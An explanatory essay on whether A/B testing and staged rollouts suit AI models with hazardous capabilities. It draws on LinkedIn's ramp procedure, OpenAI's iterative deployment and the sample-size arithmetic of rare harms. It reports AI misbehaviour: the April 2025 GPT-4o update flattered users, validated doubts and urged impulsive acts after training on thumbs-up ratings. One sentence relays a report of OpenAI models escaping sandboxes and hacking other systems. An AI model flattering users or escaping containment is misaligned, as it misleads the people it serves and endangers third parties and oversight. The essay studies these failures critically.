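# Whether ship-and-iterate release methods suit AI models with hazardous capabilities

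## How software companies test and release, and how AI developers adopted the method

Ship-and-iterate is the practice of releasing a product early and improving it based on what the company learns from live use. A company that runs a website or an app tries a change on a small share of users, measures what they do, and then widens access if the results are good or withdraws the change if they aren't. AI developers now use the same tools, and share much of the same outlook, for chatbots, coding agents and the models underneath them. Some of those models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, act on their own, or harm vulnerable users. Whether the method suits such models depends on its underlying assumptions about harm, which are easiest to see in an ordinary consumer product.

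### One change to a feed

Suppose an engineer at a social network thinks that the feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees on opening the app, should give more weight to posts that the user's friends have commented on. The engineer writes the new ranking rule and puts it behind a feature flag, a software switch that lets staff control which users get the new version without reinstalling anything. The platform then runs an A/B test, randomly assigning users to a treatment group, which gets the new ranking, or a control group, which keeps the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the groups' behaviour that is too large to be luck must come from the ranking rule.

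Before the test starts, the team names a target metric that it hopes to raise, such as comments per user per day. It also names guardrail metrics that must not worsen, such as loading time, complaints about unwanted posts, or the share of people who come back the following week. If the test finds no significant worsening in a guardrail metric, the change may be harmless, or the test may have been too small to detect the harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) works through one remedy, a non-inferiority test, in which the team fixes a margin in advance and ships only if the data rule out a worsening larger than that margin. The paper also recommends a second test, for deterioration of any size, in case the team sets the margin too wide.

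In some cases, a person no longer needs to read the results. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommendation system in which an AI agent evaluates the live tests and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A severe fall in a guardrail metric blocks the change, while a moderate one goes to a human reviewer.

The remaining question is how fast to widen access. Engineers call each widening a ramp, and a series of ramps with a chance to stop between them is a staged rollout. In *SQR* (short for speed, quality and risk), Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) describe the procedure they built at LinkedIn, which was running over 5,000 experiments a year. Staff had been choosing their own ramp sequences, and in 2015 they used more than 300 different ones. The average experiment took four ramps of about six days each, or nearly a month, and the main complaint was about speed.

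In their scheme the small early ramps exist to limit damage, and the ramp to 50 percent exists to measure. The reason is statistical. If a share *q* of traffic gets the new version and the rest stays on the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/*q*(1−*q*). That comes to 4 at an even split and about 21 at 5 percent, so a 5 percent test is some five times noisier. Waiting doesn't make up for it, because for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics extra time added little precision after the first week. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that costs 1 percent of revenue. Two weeks at 10 percent would not detect the loss, two days at 50 percent would, and the longer, seemingly more careful test would lose more money. (Fourteen days at a tenth of traffic is 1.4 full days of exposure, against one.)

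To judge whether a wider ramp is safe, they define its risk as

*R*(*q*) = |*δ*| × *g*(*r*) × *h*(*q*)

Here *δ* is the relative change in a metric among the users a software change affects, *r* is the share of traffic it affects, and *q* is the share of traffic in the treatment group. The functions *g* and *h* return *r* and *q*, but each has a minimum value, so a very bad software change counts as risky even if few people see it. Only the size of *δ* matters, not its sign, because LinkedIn had often seen a rise in a metric turn out to indicate a problem. Each metric's owner sets a tolerance *τ*, the most that any experiment may hurt that metric in a day.

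Suppose the new ranking rule affects half of all traffic and cuts daily visits by 2 percent among the people it affects, and the tolerance is 0.2 percent. At a 10 percent ramp, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is within the tolerance, but at 25 percent it rises to 0.25 percent. LinkedIn allowed steps of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent, and the procedure is to pick the largest step whose risk is tolerable, so this change could go to at most 10 percent.

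Nobody knows *δ* exactly, so every day the software compares the evidence that the risk is tolerable with the evidence that it is not. For a single metric, it recommends widening once the probability that the risk is tolerable passes about 83 percent, but it classifies a ramp as too risky only when the probability of excess risk passes about 99 percent. With these thresholds, LinkedIn accepted up to a 20 percent chance of widening a change that was too risky, but only a 1 percent chance of holding back a safe one. If seven days pass without a verdict, the software treats the change as having no effect and recommends widening. Xu and colleagues were comfortable with this because LinkedIn had other systems that caught bad experiments quickly.

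The change stays at 50 percent for at least a week, partly because a one-day test over-represents heavy users and because people react to novelty and then get used to it. The team watches more than a hundred metrics. If one of the few that matter most to the experiment falls significantly, the engineers investigate. The other metrics have a stricter threshold, to avoid false alarms. Among a hundred metrics, a single bad result blocks full release only if its p-value is below 0.001. The change then goes to everyone, sometimes after a pause of a day or less at, for example, 75 percent to check that the servers can handle the load.

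A team may also keep a long-term holdout, a small group (5 percent, for example) that stays on the old version for a month or more, to learn whether the measured gain lasts. Xu and colleagues treat this as optional and complain that most such holdouts end without anyone learning anything. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) gives a reason to take them more seriously. It simulates a new algorithm that pleases a smaller group of users and puts off a larger one. The A/B test counts as a success because the user population grows at first, but the population then settles permanently below where it started. If a holdout or a late complaint reveals trouble, the team flips the flag to return everyone to the old ranking, which is called a rollback.

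Xu and colleagues tested the procedure by replaying it on 484 past experiments. It would have brought 71 percent of them to the half-and-half stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken, and stopped the other 29 percent before they got there. When the software recommended widening after one day at 5 percent, a full week of data never reversed the recommendation. The replay measured speed and consistency but did not count how many harmful changes the procedure would catch. It could hardly have done so, because every experiment in it had already lasted a week at 50 percent.

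### What the method takes for granted

The procedure is cheap and safe for a feed as long as the harm a bad change can do meets four conditions. Each condition has influenced LinkedIn's formula or thresholds.

1. Harm shows in the metrics. The quantity *δ* is a change in something the company already counts, and a harm that nobody counts enters the formula as zero.
2. Harm is frequent enough for a test to detect. Widening after seven undecided days makes sense if whatever is too faint to see in a week is also too small to worry about.
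3. Harm stays with the users who got the change. Above the floor, risk shrinks in proportion to *q*, so starting with few people means starting with little risk.
4. Harm ends when the company reverts the change. A one-in-five chance of widening something too risky is tolerable if the mistake lasts a few days and then stops.

Even feeds meet these conditions only roughly. Xu and colleagues warn that a long spell of bad experience can drive users away for good. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The recommendation algorithm learned from what people did during the campaign. After the campaign ended, their engagement stayed higher and their feeds did not return to what they had been. Still, a misjudged ranking rule typically leads to some lost visits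 and revenue and a worse feed for a while, and a company can absorb that many times a year.

Mistakes can do more harm with AI models because some models have hazardous capabilities. These are abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that could cause severe harm if someone misuses the model or the model acts wrongly. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* relayed a Wired report that OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems. A safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use or action less likely. For example, filters on OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, reject attempts to produce sexual or violent pictures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Irreversible harm is harm that remains after the developer has withdrawn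 the model that caused it. For example, if an intruder uses a model to copy a hospital's patient records, switching off the model does not recover the copies.

The sections that follow test the four assumptions in turn, against AI releases from 2019 to late 2026.

### OpenAI buys a testing platform

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, a Seattle-area company whose platform runs A/B tests and feature flags for other firms. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*, reported that OpenAI was paying entirely in stock and was already a customer of Statsig, which had 150 employees.

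Statsig's methods came from Facebook. Its founder, Vijaye Raji, was an engineer at Microsoft before he moved to Facebook in 2011, and he left a decade later to start the company, according to Fortune (2025). When Statsig launched in 2021, GeekWire described its pitch as bringing two of Facebook's internal tools to everyone: Gatekeeper, which lets developers show a feature only to chosen users, and Deltoid, which tracks how new features affect important metrics. Raji recalled on Statsig's website that, in his experience before Facebook, senior staff had debated a feature at length before anyone wrote code. At Facebook, people wrote the code first and used tools like Gatekeeper to repeatedly build, measure and learn.

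With the purchase of Statsig, Raji took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). OpenAI wrote in the announcement that Statsig had "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Before the deal, a ChatGPT engineering manager had said in a testimonial for Statsig's *Test, launch and optimize your AI products* that "we want to iterate as fast as possible".

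A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, is more telling than either. It lists teams that rely on Statsig, including ChatGPT, Codex, subscriptions and "model measurement", and says they use it to "safely introduce new capabilities, measure impact, and roll changes forward or back". It also says the platform is becoming a company-wide standard. OpenAI has reasons to make the job sound central, and nothing in the advertisement indicates that the experimentation team decides whether to release a hazardous model. But it does indicate that the feed-testing toolkit is used close to the models themselves, as well as on the interface around them.

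Ramping has also become very easy. OpenAI offers a Statsig plugin inside Codex that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "Move this experiment to 50% rollout."

In May 2026 Amplitude, an analytics company, agreed to take over the Statsig brand and its customers from OpenAI, which kept the team that had built the technology. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI cared more about its internal capabilities than about selling testing software. In October 2026 Raji, still in his post, said in Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) that OpenAI's products reach more than 1.2 billion people a week. A 1 percent ramp across that audience would reach about 12 million people.

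### Iterative deployment as a safety doctrine

OpenAI also has a doctrine it calls iterative deployment, under which it releases successive models gradually so that developers and society learn from their use. This overlaps with the product practice, but the two are used to learn different things. An A/B test compares two versions at the same time on randomly assigned users, and a company can see within weeks which version did better on its metrics. In iterative deployment, the developer releases a model to a few people and then to more, without a control group, studies how they use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next model. Part of the aim is for society to get used to the technology, and a control group can't be used to measure that because there is no second society without the model.

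In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". By May, MIT Technology Review reported, the company was describing its plan to publish larger and larger versions as a "staged release". OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, gave an early full statement of the approach, which "emphasizes continuous iteration". The steps were to analyse the risks before release, start with a small user base, study pilots of new uses, watch how people use the model, and review incidents afterwards. The purpose was to learn at small scale before launching more widely.

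OpenAI wanted to learn from how people used its models, rather than from comparing two groups on a metric. It had prepared for people to use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, for political disinformation, so it capped the length of the text the model could produce. When it looked at real use, it found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It also found in a pilot study that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules.

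OpenAI was using the phrase "iterative deployment" by 28 September 2022, when it opened DALL·E to anyone who wanted to sign up. Its announcement said that scaling the system responsibly had "required an iterative deployment approach", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) repeated the explanation the same day. Access had started with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then grown by 1,000 people a week, and reached more than 1.5 million. OpenAI picked the first 200 by hand, whereas LinkedIn would have drawn them at random in a gradual release. On 30 November, OpenAI's (2022) post introducing ChatGPT included a section headed "Iterative deployment", which presented the release as the latest step in that process and asked users to report harmful outputs.

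A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, makes the doctrine a principle and ties it to a view of how AI develops. If powerful AI were to arrive in one sudden jump, it would make sense to practice for it by treating today's systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI says it handled GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. The statement allows exceptions when a model's risks outweigh its benefits. OpenAI may then confine the model to a controlled environment or to trusted users, or release only tools that the model helped make.

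Both practices now apply to the same models. The doctrine covers how a new model is released and who gets it first. After release, the developer keeps changing the model and A/B tests the changes, much as a software company tests a new ranking rule for a feed. OpenAI A/B tested the GPT-4o update that it shipped and withdrew in April 2025.

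## What user metrics show about a model, and what they miss

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, flatters them and endorses their plans whether or not they are right. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It acknowledges that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

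Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the people who got the new version seemed to like it, probably in part because it flattered them. If so, the harmful behavior improved the metrics.

### The four checks before launch

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the post-mortem a year later. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into a single candidate model, and reviewed it. In spring 2025 the review had four main parts.

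Offline evaluations score the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. For the April update these scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour, though no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the process.

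In the expert spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk at length with the candidate model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with misuse by malicious users and with the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress, so a poor result would not by itself stop a release. For models that might be at the frontier, staff also tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could pass all these checks and still praise an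 ordinary user's bad business plan.

OpenAI ran the A/B test last, on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and usage patterns. The results were positive.

### How thumbs-up data weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals score whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and appeals to users. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

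This was not a foolish idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The trouble is that people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The older signals, taken together, score the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, because the post-mortem does not give the real ones.) If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the older signals have the rest, the totals are

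candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.375. At a weight of 0.2 it scores 0.72 against 0.58 for the flattering answer, and at 0.5 it scores 0.60 against 0.70. When the flattering answer scores higher, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company decided that flattery was good.

The same arithmetic shows how staff could test each change separately and find nothing wrong. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two different changes each raise it by 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but making both brings the weight to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI's early assessment described a similar interaction. The update combined the thumbs signal with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI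 believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The A/B test was also not an independent check, because its metrics included thumbs-up ratings, which were part of what the model had just learned to get. The ratings were therefore likely to rise, and they could have risen whether the new answers were better or merely more flattering.

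### Launch and rollback

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users. A week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and was complete on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they started replacing the model with an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours and finished on Tuesday 29 April, five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,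 according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The reversal went fairly well, but public ridicule revealed much of what the A/B test should have caught. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and complained at once. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The complaints do not contradict the A/B result, because an average can rise while a minority of users is appalled, in this case rightly.

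The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' vibe checks. That criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight. The testers' doubts were vague, and a company that held back every update over a vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could still have investigated them. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out.

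### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, because they feared for their jobs. Their account matches OpenAI's on the main events and the cause, but adds to it in several places.

OpenAI's post-mortem describes one candidate model. According to the newspaper, engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it every day. The post-mortem mentions only "usage patterns". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun to track how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company at the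 time. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

The two accounts differ most over what the experts noticed. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had found HH off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. These statements could both be true if people discussed the problem on Slack but nobody formally objected, and OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The employees' account is less flattering to the company, because in it the specialists had identified the fault by name and OpenAI still gave more weight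 to the metrics.

OpenAI said the model it rolled back to had more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified that model as GG, released in late March, and counted it among the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to roll back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding.

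In an A/B test, a company judges a chatbot update against the version already in use, including any faults that version has. If the current version flatters users and they like it, an update that flatters them equally will show no change, and a more honest one will score worse.

### Why flattery does well in a test

None of this shows that flattery harms users beyond irritating them. The best evidence of further harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all four, the readers had ruled against the poster and GPT-4o had taken the poster's side.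 Each participant read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that agreed with the readers.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

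People who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, and they were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's sense of being in the right rose by 62 and 43 percent and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28 and 21 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

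Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described the model as objective or fair.

The flattering model in the live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 such models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In cases where the Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models endorsed that person's actions 51 percent of the time.

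The experiments had no neutral model, which is an obvious weakness. Participants got either approval or disapproval, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people into an apology. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), gives this doubt some support. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. The size of the harm from one conversation therefore depends a good deal on the comparison. But people still preferred flattery when a neutral chatbot was available. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the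 sycophantic one, usually because they felt it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

Suppose a company runs the live-chat experiment as an ordinary A/B test and gives half the users the flattering model. Their ratings go up, more of them come back, and the guardrail metrics hold steady or improve. All of these results support a launch. But the company's logs don't record whether a user apologises to a sister or a flatmate, so the test misses the apologies that users would have made without the flattery.

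One step in this argument rests on stated intentions, because Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did. The employees' account of HH describes actual behaviour, but it is second-hand and gives no figures. The two sources agree despite having different weaknesses.

LinkedIn's ramp formula, which treats a rise in a metric as no safer than a fall, would have helped a little here. Under that formula, an unusually large jump in the number of users returning each day would be a reason to slow the rollout and look at some conversations.

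OpenAI had reason to be wary of high usage. With researchers at MIT, it had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The finding does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. But it means a rise in usage could be good or bad news, and the metric alone does not show which. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

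### People in neither group

The people harmed by a model's hazardous capabilities are usually not its users, so user metrics miss the harm. Suppose a company tests a new model on some of its users, and one of them uses it to break into a hospital's computers. This person would look like an excellent customer in the company's data, because they send many messages, come back every day and give a thumbs-up when the code works. No user metric records what happened to the patients whose records were stolen, even if some of them happen to be in the test.

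An A/B test would miss account break-ins caused by a new model even if the company asked users about them. Suppose it asked every user each month whether anyone had broken into one of their accounts. Let *b* be the rate of break-ins without the new model, and let the rate rise to *b* + *kq* when a share *q* of users has the model, since more attackers then have it too. Attackers don't choose victims based on which version of a chatbot the victims use, so the rate is *b* + *kq* in both the treatment and control groups. The difference between the groups, which is all an A/B test estimates, is therefore zero however large *k* is. To measure *k*, the company would have to compare whole populations, for example before and after the release, and rule out the effects of everything else that had changed.

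The assumption that *kq* shrinks in proportion to *q* is also optimistic, because a test group of 1 percent of users may contain one skilled attacker who can reach millions of people outside it.

OpenAI does not rely on user metrics to show whether a model could harm people who don't use it, for example through cyberattacks. In 2025 it kept its checks for dangerous abilities separate from those metrics, and it still tests for such abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models meant for wide use. The company treats all three as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The results in such documents mostly come from tests outside live use, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* explains.

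User metrics can still favor weaker safeguards. A refusal annoys the person who receives it, and some of those people have legitimate reasons for asking, such as a security engineer testing her own company's network. Their annoyance lowers ratings and return visits, but the data don't show the attacks that refusals prevented. An A/B test of a stricter safeguard will therefore tend to measure the annoyance and miss the prevented attacks, while a test of a looser one will tend to show happier users and miss any additional attacks. If user metrics and safety evidence are combined into one overall score, that score will be biased against the safeguard.

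### Whether better metrics would fix this

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix after the GPT-4o case, though a natural response is that OpenAI lacked a metric and should add it. OpenAI promised to formally treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and give more weight to spot checks. In some cases, it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

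OpenAI quickly added the sycophancy evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied the next major model in August 2025, listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the results. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In real traffic from early A/B tests, OpenAI found sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. The testing method improved along with the model, because the A/B test now measured sycophancy directly as well as users' opinions.

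In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the accompanying update, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. By August 2026 it was also publishing safety results for an incremental update, in line with the post-mortem's lesson that no launch is "small". *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports scores on difficult conversations drawn from real use.

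It is harder to tell how far OpenAI kept the other promises. A published score proves that the company measures sycophancy, but not that a bad score would stop a launch the product team wanted, which was the issue in April 2025. The alpha phase was a weak commitment because OpenAI planned it only for some cases. It could be useful, since volunteers write down what bothers them, and written complaints exposed HH. But people who volunteer to test chatbots are unlikely to resemble the users whom flattery hurts most.

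*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the lower flattery scores but warns that, by training against that measure, a company may end up teaching its models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. Users complained about obvious flattery within a day or two. Subtler flattery might get past both the users and the evaluation.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised a different remedy, which was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment, 1,364 people either talked about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or were in a control group without one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful throughout and felt better after talking to it, and their sense that it understood them grew over time. They spent no less time with other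 people but reported slightly less satisfaction with those interactions, 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect is small and three weeks is not long. Still, a company that asked users after three weeks only how satisfied they were with the chatbot would have picked the sycophantic one and missed their lower satisfaction with other people.

Product metrics remained influential after the repair. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The memo he linked to included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This is what one would expect when a new version is judged against a more flattering predecessor.

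Outside researchers can check a company's claims, but their findings may not last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit of how two ChatGPT models handled 14 scenarios, each 20 turns long. When the auditors tested the same API endpoint (the address other software uses to reach a model) twice, two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. An audit like this is only useful if the developer announces changes to the model.

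TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports complaints in late 2026 that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, though the reviewer's own five tests did not support them. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on people's taste for agreeable AI, describes a more informative experiment by Braiden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026. In it, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and wanted to use it again, while those who got the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies and felt that they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and mental effort.

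The technical fix may be easy. Lee also cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that endorsed a user's delusions by 73.8 percent. A company could quickly add such an instruction to its default chatbot. But if these experiments are any guide, users would enjoy the product less and come back less often, so the version without the instruction would do better in an A/B test.

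## Rare harms and the size of the test

GPT-4o's flattery was so common that users noticed it within a day or two. Many of the harms developers fear most are far rarer. Even when a company measures the right thing, whether its test catches a rare harm depends mainly on how many people are in the test.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a company gives a new model to *n* users, watches for one particular harm, and sees no cases. Let *p* be the true chance that the harm strikes any one user. If each user's risk is independent of everyone else's, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean result very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against a high *p*. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would have given the result less than a 5 percent chance. The borderline value satisfies

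(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution, which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so the equation becomes *np* = 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if nothing goes wrong among *n* users, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harm is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

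Drug-safety staff use the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is to calculate the frequency from 3/*n*, even though this can make a side effect look more common than it is. LinkedIn's software could instead underestimate an effect, because it treated a change as having none if the results were still inconclusive after seven days.

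If an AI product has a billion users and a harm strikes one user in 100 million, a 1 percent stage contains 10 million people and an expected 0.1 cases. The chance of seeing none is about 90 percent. Full release would then lead to about ten cases. The table shows the same harm at each of LinkedIn's ramp steps, generously assuming that the company hears of every case.

| Share of users | People exposed | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none | Cases at full release that a clean result cannot rule out |
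|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 300 |
| 5% | 50 million | 0.5 | 61% | 60 |
| 10% | 100 million | 1 | 37% | 30 |
| 25% | 250 million | 2.5 | 8% | 12 |
| 50% | 500 million | 5 | 0.7% | 6 |

The last column comes from the rule of three. A clean result among 10 million people is compatible with a rate of 3 in 10 million, which means 300 cases among a billion. The company would have to expose 300 million people, nearly a third of its users, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of the one-in-100-million harm, and a stage that large would do little to limit the damage.

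Ten bad outcomes among a billion users would not matter for a new feed ranking, but they would matter a great deal if each were a break-in at a hospital.

### Detecting a doubled rate

Many harms already happen at some rate without the new version, so one case proves little. The test has to show that the new version made the harm more common. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each arm (the treatment group or the control group) is

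*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

Suppose the new version doubles a harm from 1 in 100,000 users to 2 in 100,000. The squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.00003, and the squared difference is 0.0000000001, so the test needs about 2.35 million users in each arm. Such a test detects a harm only after enough people have suffered it, in this case about 24 in the control group and 47 in the treatment group.

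When a small starting rate *p*₁ doubles, the formula reduces to about 23.5/*p*₁ users per arm. Detecting a doubling from one in a million therefore takes 23.5 million users per arm, and from one in 100 million it takes 2.35 billion, which is more people than the product has. The same arithmetic is one reason that vaccine trials enrol tens of thousands of people. A stricter threshold raises the numbers further. At the 0.001 level that LinkedIn used for secondary metrics, detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes about 5.1 million users per arm.

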